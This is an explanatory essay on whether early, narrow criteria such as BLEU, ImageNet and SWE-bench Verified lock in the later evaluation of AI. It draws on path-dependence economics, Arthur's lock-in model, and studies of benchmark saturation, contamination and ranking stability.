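# How early, narrow test criteria shape the later evaluation of AI

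## Benchmarks, certificates and what lock-in means

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, so that people can decide how to use them. Every evaluation needs a criterion, which states what counts as success and sets the threshold or comparison for deciding whether a system has achieved it. People usually write a criterion with a particular kind of system in mind. AI systems have become far more general, but some older criteria are still in use. A common worry is that these criteria now lock in how people judge newer systems.

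### A translation score that spread

BLEU, a score for machine translation, is a well-documented case. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* as a cheap way to judge translations. Human judges could take weeks or months to grade a system's output, but developers were changing their systems daily and wanted to know which changes helped. The IBM team described the score as an "understudy" for the judges, to be used when developers needed a quick answer.

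To compute it, a program compares a machine's translation with one or more translations by people. It works out what fraction of the machine's single words also appear in the human versions, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It caps the count for each word or run at the largest number of times that any one human version contains it, so a machine cannot score well by repeating a common word. Output that consists of "the" seven times, against a human sentence with two, gets 2/7 and not 7/7. The four fractions, p1 to p4, then go into a formula:

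BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ × (log p1 + log p2 + log p3 + log p4) )

BP penalizes output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the human versions and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r the length of the closest human versions. BLEU scores run from 0 to 1. Papineni's team tested BLEU on 500 sentences that three commercial programs and two people had translated from Chinese, and it ranked the five in the same order as human judges did. The trial was small, but the team intended BLEU only for a small job.

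Researchers later used BLEU to evaluate programs that write summaries, answer questions or hold conversations. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. For comparisons between whole translation systems, most correlations were 0.70 or higher, which Reiter considered good enough for BLEU's original use. Outside translation the correlations were poor, and Reiter concluded that the evidence did not support using BLEU there.

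BLEU is still common in research on dialogue. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the main tasks in open-ended text generation. BLEU was the most frequent automatic score in the dialogue papers. They suggest this is partly because older datasets typically supply a single "gold standard" answer, and BLEU is a fast way to measure overlap with it. A modern language model can give a good reply that shares few words with that answer, and the reply will get a low BLEU score. Grading by language models has also become common, rising from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

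### Who sets the criteria

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. BLEU, for example, is a scoring rule that becomes part of a benchmark when researchers apply it to a fixed set of sentences. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, add a public leaderboard to the definition. They trace the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, was trying to find out whether the AI projects it funded were making progress.

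So a funder set some of the early criteria. Today academics write benchmarks, and so do the companies whose models are ranked. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, see a tension in the companies' role, because companies also use evaluations as marketing and as evidence in arguments about regulation. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while a business considering buying it uses the same phrase for finding out whether it can automate a task.

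Standards bodies work more slowly. They publish technical documents that experts have agreed on. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), for example, has a clause on general and narrow AI. Anyone can publish a benchmark without such agreement, although Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and governments often talk about evaluations as if they were standards. Regulators can make a criterion binding, often by requiring certification, which is a formal finding by the maker or an outside body that a product meets stated criteria.

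The practical difference between a benchmark and a certificate appears when somebody wants to stop using one. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and announcements of new models came to include scores on it as standard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave it up in February 2026. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model that the company checked could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, a sign that the material had been in the training data. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop reporting scores and recommend another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group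 that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

When the law requires a certificate before a device can be sold, a manufacturer who thinks the test is obsolete still has to pass it, and an engineer with a better test has to persuade the regulator. Benchmarks have no legal force, but according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the field's problems, researchers are still expected to report results on the dominant ones, even where a more specific benchmark would suit their work better.

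### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and what a score means

A narrow system does one task or a few related ones. A program that reads handwritten digits is an extreme example. In MNIST, the best-known benchmark for this task, the program has to name the digit in each of a set of small greyscale images. Current methods get about 99.87% right. The criterion was easy to choose because each answer is either right or wrong.

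A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, most of which its makers did not specify when they built it. European Union law similarly defines these models as ones that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, as a typical example.

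Product regulators keep open-ended use out of their tests by having the maker declare what the product is for, which is called its intended purpose. For example, a firm declares that its software is for finding fractures on X-rays, and the regulator judges the software against that use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that the idea comes from EU product-safety law and fits badly with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which have no specific purpose.

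Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. When OpenAI's GPT-4 received a passing score on the American bar exam, the result made headlines, but Abdu and Jacobs remark that being a lawyer is different from being able to pass the exam. The exam's designers could assume that a candidate who passed also had the ordinary abilities of an adult with a legal education, but somebody has to check whether a model has them.

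Freiesleben and Zezulka assess the validity of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. One of their examples is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort images into predefined classes. A low error rate on ImageNet supports the claim that a model will do well on new images of the same sort, provided that its developers did not train it on the test images and that those images form a large enough random sample. The claim that the field is getting better at image classification in general also requires evidence that the results carry over to other collections of images and that the ImageNet task fairly represents image classification as a whole.

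On this account, an unchanged criterion can support fewer conclusions once people apply it to different systems. BLEU, for example, can help to show which of two translation programs is better, but it is much less useful for comparing two chatbots.

### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. The economic historian Douglas Puffert's standard example, in *Path Dependence*, is railway gauge, the width between the rails. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although most engineers have favoured a broader one. The British engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle and kept to it. Later railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they had to connect with.

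Such a process can end in lock-in, where users stay with an option because any one of them who left without the others would lose more than they gained. A railway that widened its track while its neighbours did not could have run better trains, but not on its neighbours' lines. The switching cost is what a user loses by moving. For an AI test, this can include comparability with past results, the use of software and training that people have built around the old test, and, in the case of certificates, legal certainty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on existential risk from AI, similarly uses path dependence to explain how history channels a development and lock-in to explain how a choice becomes hard to reverse. An early choice can therefore have a lasting effect without locking anyone in, if that effect is easy to undo.

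Writers on AI often use these words more loosely. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) uses "path dependence" to mean that a few popular benchmarks steer research, since teams tend to optimise what the benchmarks measure. A benchmark could steer research in this way even if everyone abandoned it two years later.

A benchmark's age alone is weak evidence of lock-in. Puffert describes the durability of equipment as the most trivial form of path dependence, in which a firm keeps an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it, and the effect ends when the machine wears out. None of the original gauge-specific railway equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge is, so durability cannot be the whole explanation. A benchmark that stays in results tables only because nobody has updated them is more like the old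 machine than the gauge.

Popularity may also be deserved. The economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on it first. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert concludes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's account of the typing schools. Both sides could be right, since a keyboard can owe its position to an accident and still be nearly as good as the alternative.

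A test can also persist because interested parties protect it. A company has a reason to keep citing a benchmark on which its own model leads, and a firm that already holds a certificate has a reason to oppose a new test that it would also have to pass. If these parties lost their influence, other users might easily leave the test, whereas under lock-in they would stay even if nobody defended it. Protection and lock-in can be hard to separate because the difficulty of switching gives established firms an advantage worth defending.

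### Four claims in one

Someone who says that early criteria lock in the evaluation of AI is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In the simplest sense, lock-in means that a criterion stays in use. Counts showing steady use over many years would support this, and a sharp fall in use once newer tests appeared would count against it. BLEU easily meets this definition, at least up to 2025.

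A second claim is that the criterion persists because it came early. It would support this claim if a later test, at least as good, failed to win users because of what they would lose by switching. The claim would be weaker if a later test quickly displaced the old one, or if the old test kept beating its rivals on quality. The evidence from BLEU is mixed. It had an early start, but it is also quick, cheap and repeatable, which would attract users even if it were new. The older datasets with one reference answer are better evidence that history matters.

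A further claim is that the criterion shapes how people judge later, more general systems. Evaluators or regulators applying the old criterion, or a close copy of it, to general-purpose models would support this claim. It would count against the claim if new tests that were not derived from the old one had more influence on decisions. Dialogue researchers still report BLEU, but Yang and colleagues also found that papers using language-model graders emphasize qualities such as helpfulness and non-toxicity, which are not part of BLEU's formula.

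The last claim is that the result is worse than an available alternative. A direct comparison would support this if it showed that another test predicted real performance better, at a cost users could bear. The claim would fail if the alternative were no more accurate, or if switching to it cost more than the improvement was worth. Reiter's low correlations show that BLEU is a poor guide outside translation, but not that another test is better. Yang and colleagues studied one alternative, language-model graders, by looking at how well they agree with people. Agreement was moderately high on overall quality, but the median correlation on fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower, and only 37% of the papers that used such graders reported checking them against human judgement. The graders may well be better than BLEU for judging the overall quality of a chatbot's replies, but it is still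 unclear whether they are better for judging fluency and coherence.

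## The case that early criteria lock in later evaluation

The argument that early criteria lock in later evaluation of AI comes mostly from economics. In the 1980s, Paul David and Brian Arthur worked out how a market could settle on one option largely by accident and then stay with it, even though everyone was free to switch. Others have since applied the idea to benchmarks and, most recently, to safety tests for AI models.

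### Typists and typewriters

The QWERTY keyboard began as a remedy for a mechanical fault. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to make jams rarer. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout. Their changes included moving the R to the top row so that a salesman could type TYPE WRITER using that row alone.

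QWERTY had a weak start. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the beginning of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold machines that had no typebars to jam, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David argues that touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and its inventors designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was more useful to an office if it could easily hire people who knew the layout, and a layout was more worth learning if many offices used it. Each new QWERTY machine or typist therefore made the next person more likely to choose QWERTY. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to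 the typists. By the 1980s one Apple computer had a built-in switch to the rival Dvorak layout, but David doubted that many people would use it.

He compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour, so that colour becomes more likely on the next draw. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour's share will approach 100%, but nobody can predict which. David called his keyboard story "simply illustrative" and left open how often such lock-in happens, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happened even with the keyboard.

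### Arthur's model, applied to tests

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the idea a simple mathematical form. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. The value of an option is the user's own preference plus a gain for each earlier adopter:

value of A = a + s × nA

value of B = b + s × nB

Here a and b are the user's own valuations of A and B, nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each option, and s is the gain per earlier adopter. A user with b greater than a would choose B if nobody else had chosen yet. The online explanation *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that this user will still choose A when nA − nB is greater than (b − a)/s.

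Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two tests and values test A at 6 and test B at 10, perhaps because B measures something closer to what the evaluator wants to know. Each earlier user of a test adds 0.5 to its value, because a test with more users comes with more published results and better software. The evaluator will pick A if it has had over 8 more users than B, since (10 − 6)/0.5 = 8.

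Now suppose that half of all evaluators have the opposite tastes, and that the two groups arrive in random order. While the lead is small, everyone picks their own favourite, so the lead drifts at random. Once either test is more than 8 users ahead, everyone picks it, including those who would have preferred the other. Arthur proved that one test eventually gets that far ahead. If the tests start level, each has an even chance of winning, but a lead of three users gives A roughly a two-in-three chance.

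An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives a more everyday example. Cars arrive on an island that has no rule about which side of the road to use. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, the rest follow, and a dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side. Arthur points out that anyone who later said that side won because it was better would be wrong.

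Suppose a better test, C, appears when A has 30 users. A newcomer values C at 14 but gets 6 + 0.5 × 30 = 21 from A, so chooses A. If all 30 users moved to C together, each would get 14 + 0.5 × 30 = 29. (This comparison counts everyone now using a test, while Arthur's model counts only earlier adopters.) Even a group of 15 would gain by moving, since each would get 21.5, but anyone who moved alone would get only 14.5. The web page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with an old technology in such a case as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by switching alone, although everyone would be better off if they switched together.

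C's problem is partly that it appeared late. If it had appeared when A had 10 users, a newcomer would have got 11 from A and would have chosen C. With A at 30 users, a funder who wanted newcomers to adopt C would have to offer the first of them a reward worth more than 7, and the reward needed would grow with every user A gained before the funder acted. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse lock-in.

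The model fits tests required for certification better than tests researchers choose for their papers. Arthur assumed that adopting one technology tends to rule out the other and that each user chooses only once. A researcher can report results on both A and C and choose again for the next paper, so C can gain users before anyone abandons A. A manufacturer that needs a particular certificate to sell its product has much less freedom.

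The size and sign of s also matter. If other users stopped adding value after the first 15, A could never be worth more than 13.5 to the newcomer, who would choose C. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so the competing options share the market. A public benchmark can behave similarly, because its questions are more likely to end up in training data as it circulates more widely, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The case for lock-in therefore needs evidence that each additional user of a test makes it more attractive to the next user, and that this effect outweighs the damage from questions leaking into training data.

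### Tests that help to confirm themselves

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, look for such an effect in the history of IQ tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first one in 1905 to help schools identify children with learning difficulties. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests more broadly, to sort pupils into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones.

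This kind of sorting can make a test seem to predict success better than it does. If a school gives more resources to children with high scores, those children are likely to do better later, and people will then say the test predicted their success. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also cite research on teachers who wrongly expect less of Black pupils. These low expectations can discourage the pupils and lower their results, which people later cite as proof that the expectations were right.

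They argue that benchmarks do something similar to AI models. A type of model that scores well attracts researchers, money and software, which help it improve. Other types miss out on this support and do worse on the next round of tests. They note that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which use probabilities to represent uncertainty, would perform if they had received as much work as neural networks. A benchmark can fairly compare today's versions of the two, but it cannot separate the merit of an approach from the effort that earlier comparisons brought it.

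Computer hardware can strengthen this effect. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which argues that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Programmers write more software for popular hardware, so ideas that need other hardware fall further behind. Tests could be favored in much the same way, since a benchmark that runs overnight on standard equipment costs a research team far less than one that needs robots or months of human observation, even if the second is more informative.

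People who make this case also cite *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, which argues that a model's rank can depend heavily on which tasks a benchmark happens to include, and that researchers feel pressure to use the benchmarks their community uses. Developers also know what earlier models got right and wrong on the same benchmark, and they design new models accordingly. So they know more about how to do well on a test that has been in use for years than on a new one.

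Dehghani's team also found that where no benchmark is dominant, researchers can choose whichever datasets and measures make their own model look good, which the team calls "rigging". This complicates the case against established benchmarks, because agreeing on one is an obvious way to prevent rigging.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as an example of how the choice of tasks may favour one design. By their count, seven of its eight tasks are sequence-matching tasks, in which a model compares one stretch of text with another. They ask how far this helped the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and which other approaches researchers neglected as a result. They raise a similar question about image recognition, where computers rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, but the usual benchmarks don't penalise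 this. These are good questions, but neither example shows what would have happened under different tests. Transformers have also done well on many tasks that nobody chose with GLUE in mind.

### Benchmarks and deep learning

The most detailed historical evidence comes from Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people from different periods of AI research and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords linked to five approaches to AI. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to grow rapidly in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

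Koch and Peterson partly blame the way researchers build careers. DARPA introduced benchmarking in speech recognition, and it spread to most of the field. A record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main conferences. The safest project is therefore a small change to whichever method holds the record. After 2012 that method was usually a neural network, and the surest way to improve one was to make it larger and train it on more data. An unnamed Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that the gains from doing so might shrink, but "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

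Most of this is about a type of model becoming dominant rather than a test, but one detail in their history is more directly about criteria. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Readers could see how quickly a method learned as well as how accurate it eventually became. Tables that give only the final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs, so researchers who cared about learning from little data lost a standard way of showing that their methods were good at it.

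*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later revision of the paper, describes an "intricate symbiosis" between benchmarking and deep learning. Researchers judged models by accuracy, and large neural networks were exceptionally accurate. But these networks are so hard to understand that reviewers could no longer easily judge them in other ways, such as by asking whether the theory behind a method was sound. Reviewers came to depend on benchmark scores even more. This explains how the success of one kind of model could weaken the alternatives to the test that favoured it.

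If Koch and Peterson are right, a general criterion became entrenched: accuracy on a fixed dataset. Individual datasets could still come and go, and counts of how often researchers use them would show whether they do. The account ends in 2021, when Koch and Peterson thought it was too early to tell whether general-purpose models would change the pattern. They credit benchmarking with much of AI's rapid progress and do not claim that the field would have done better without it. They also think it is impossible to answer whether such a narrow field is better or worse at producing knowledge than a more exploratory one.

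### From intelligence to safety

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They believe researchers now apply methods built for measuring intelligent behaviour to questions about safety, without first checking that the methods work there.

The case begins with the kinds of tasks that benchmarks have measured well. For most of the field's history, AI researchers studied whether machines could behave intelligently by using tasks whose answers do not depend on who is judging. A photograph either contains a bird or it does not, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Such tasks are easy to score automatically, and decades of experience have given researchers some confidence that systems with better scores are generally better systems.

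Their next premise is that the question has changed, and that people increasingly ask whether machines can behave intelligently while also being safe, understandable to humans and "aligned" (roughly, acting in line with human values). As evidence, they cite the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded, the teams working on these subjects at the leading companies, and recent prizes at major conferences.

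The argument depends most on its third premise, that nobody can look up the answers to these newer questions. People have to decide through discussion what counts as aligned or safe, and they disagree. Researchers have proposed several conflicting accounts of alignment, and some widely used definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once under reasonable assumptions. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a researcher can state any one of these definitions precisely, but they argue that this does not make it the right definition.

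The fourth premise is that researchers nevertheless use the old approach. For example, they score models on measures of bias or on how often the models refuse harmful requests. Lotfi and colleagues regard these scores as real progress, but say nobody has yet established that the scores track the underlying goals. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar pattern in science more widely, where researchers came to use a method for evaluating machine-learning systems to justify claims that benchmarks were not originally designed to support.

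The last step, which draws on Arthur, is that once researchers have built software, shared procedures and careers around one measure of safety, a later measure will struggle to attract users even if it is better. In the worked example, test A could be refusal rates, and test C might be one nobody has invented yet. The field could then end up with a definition of safety mainly because it was the first that was easy to score. Lotfi and colleagues add that regulators are starting to build benchmark practices into law, and that assumptions are far harder to revise once they become legal standards.

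The third premise seems right about alignment in general, but its line between old and new questions is too tidy. Whether an AI agent can break into a particular computer is a safety question, and its answer is as definite as the result of a game of Go. People still have to decide how much of this ability they will tolerate, but they can measure it first. Some of the older questions never had a single right answer. There are many good ways to translate a sentence, which is one reason BLEU was only an approximation of translation quality.

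The evidence for the fourth and fifth premises is thinner. An unvalidated measure may still be a good one, and Lotfi and colleagues do not identify an established safety benchmark that has kept out a better alternative. They concede a version of this point, since nobody can observe research that was never done. They respond by comparing the problem to conservation, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. They also cite a 2020 analysis of AI papers by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which found that the range of topics had stopped growing, although they accept that the cost of computing and the influence of industry probably contributed. Their argument is a good reason to be careful about settling on safety criteria early, but it does not show that the field has already settled on the wrong ones.

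Some critics would reply that safety needs more measurement. Lotfi and colleagues agree that researchers should develop better measures, and they do not want to abandon benchmarks. They object to making a score the main basis for choosing between ideas before anyone has checked what the score means. Among other things, they propose that conferences rank papers in several ways at once, so that a paper with a new approach could be accepted without improving on a benchmark.

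### The objection from neural networks

The history of neural networks looks like a counterexample to this argument, because a benchmark helped overturn the field's prejudice against them instead of entrenching it. Neural networks were out of fashion in the early 2000s, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma" around deep learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. Wilson thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might not have accepted it even now.

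Lotfi and colleagues do not dispute the success. They reply that researchers can use a benchmark to choose only among ideas that somebody has kept developing. Frank Rosenblatt worked on neural networks in the 1950s, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton in the 1980s, and Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun through the 1990s and 2000s, when much of the field had moved on to other methods. Lotfi and colleagues compare this with the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which were once part of the jaw and became useful for hearing only much later. If researchers judge everything by its present score, they may drop ideas whose use is not yet apparent. Lotfi and colleagues add that success in measuring capability is no evidence that the same approach will work for safety.

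Proponents of this view also think that benchmarks can delay good ideas. Researchers had tried using neural networks for translation by 1997, but such systems could not compete with the older statistical ones until about 2014. A new approach had to match systems that had been tuned for years, on tests and software that suited those older systems.

The delay has a simpler explanation, however. Lotfi and colleagues themselves provide part of this explanation when they note that neural translation became competitive after computing power, data and training methods had improved. Koch and Peterson likewise report that neural networks in the early 2000s were slow and difficult to train. The older systems may have been better before those improvements, in which case the benchmark results were correct. Researchers may still have been wrong to treat those results as a forecast.

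Neural networks fell out of favour at a time when AI had no shared benchmarks. According to Koch and Peterson, interest in them collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved the limits of simple networks and harshly criticised most of the work on them. Reputation and personal rivalry counted for a great deal then, so a field that relied less on scores would not necessarily be more open to unfashionable ideas.

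AlexNet's victory shows that an unpopular model can win on a test that people already trust. Lock-in, however, would mean that a better test cannot win users from an established one. The history of ImageNet itself is more relevant to that claim, and does not support it. The dataset was introduced only in 2009 and was far larger than anything academic machine learning researchers had used before. Three years later, a result on it was enough to change the direction of the field.

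## The case that tests are replaced when they stop being useful

Once the leading models all get nearly the same score on a benchmark, a researcher with a better model can no longer use that benchmark to show the improvement. Anyone can publish a harder one, and researchers then have a reason to adopt it without being told to. If this is right, AI testing largely corrects itself. In terms of Arthur's model, an old test eventually loses its value to the next user, however many people have used it before.

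MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fits this account. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter co-written by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, reproduces MNIST's leaderboard from 1999, when error rates ran from 12% for the simplest method down to 0.7%. Researchers now widely consider the test too easy for current work. The US Postal Service had released a set of 9,298 digits before MNIST, which were harder to classify and included some that people cannot read, but its earlier release did not make it the standard.

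### Why moving is cheap

The statistician David Donoho gives a reason to expect that researchers can switch to new tests easily. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes AI's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of public data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and open competitions on shared benchmarks. Where a field has all three, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. In 1988, by contrast, researchers got the first version of TIMIT, a DARPA-funded speech-recognition dataset, on a CD-ROM.

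Donoho was explaining the speed of research, but his point also applies to tests. A new benchmark can use the same websites and software as the old one, so its first users give up less by switching. But these services also make it easy to keep using the old one, and software built up around ImageNet for years.

Donoho accepts that chance may decide which models people build. He argues in a footnote that other designs, cheaper to run and easier to explain, could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If one of them had entered the competition, it might have attracted the investment that went to neural networks. Donoho thinks progress would still have been striking, but with "different stars".

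### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure when a benchmark stops separating the best models. They take the gap between the top score and the fifth-best score, and divide it by its standard error (SE), a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models are too close to tell apart, and Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" saturation. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82.

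By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on how they adjust for test size. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. If the example above used all 10,000, its index would fall almost to zero. When they tried full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

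Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks that were in active use, so people were evidently still using many tests that did little to separate the leading models. Saturation gives people a reason to stop using a test, but they don't all stop at once.

Replacement tests can also stop being useful quickly. OpenAI reports that pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding test it recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One remedy is a "dynamic" benchmark, for which people keep collecting questions that current models get wrong. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates of this kind. But *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by Hardt's group that progress on dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

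### Wrong scores, right rankings

An old test may also deserve to last. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the usual complaints that fixed tests narrow research, invite gaming, and over time may lead researchers to build models that exploit quirks in the data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these complaints and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. Researchers put their test data on the internet and tuned their models against it for years, even though, according to statistical theory, they should have kept it hidden.

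Hardt responds that a benchmark is useful for its ranking of models. A model's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another, but the models often rank in the same order on both. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better, and a narrow test may show that long after its scores have become misleading.

Much of the evidence comes from when image classification was the most prominent task in machine learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. They then tested about a decade's worth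 of models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The rankings hardly moved, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
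| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 70% on the old images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. If researchers had only been fitting their models to the old images, later gains should have shrunk on the new images.

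Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, varying how many workers had to agree that a picture showed the object. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test for the version with the most agreement, and 12 points lower for the version with the least. All the labels were correct, so the 14-point gap came from a seemingly minor decision about which photographs to include.

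The experiment does not rule out the possibility that years of reuse may have inflated all the original scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. The new tests were also made using the same method as the originals, so they would share any flaws in it.

### A deliberately different ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, like ImageNet, but with unrelated classes and a different way of choosing images. Software selected the images by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six well-known model designs from scratch, from AlexNet to the much newer ConvNeXt, with the same tuning budget for each.

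The best model reached only about 50% on ImageNot, against 85% on ImageNet, but the six models ranked in the same order on both. Each also improved on its predecessors by roughly as much as it had on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that researchers could have made the same advances if they had used ImageNot instead.

The ImageNot experiment is the most direct reply to the worry that the field's choice of tests favoured one line of research. If the same designs win on a very different dataset, it matters less which dataset came first. But all six designs had already succeeded on ImageNet. Researchers would probably have dropped a design that did badly there, even if it would have done well on ImageNot, so the comparison could not include such a design. Both datasets also share a criterion, naming the object in a picture from the web. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the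 choice of pictures mattered little, but much weaker evidence about the choice of criterion.

### Language models and uneven preparation

Hardt and others have since found that rankings of language models are less dependable. The ImageNet competitors all used the same training images, whereas each language model developer uses its own collection of text, and some include a lot of material that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task", which means practising the type of question without necessarily seeing the actual questions. They regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

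One study compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on questions similar to those in the tests. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

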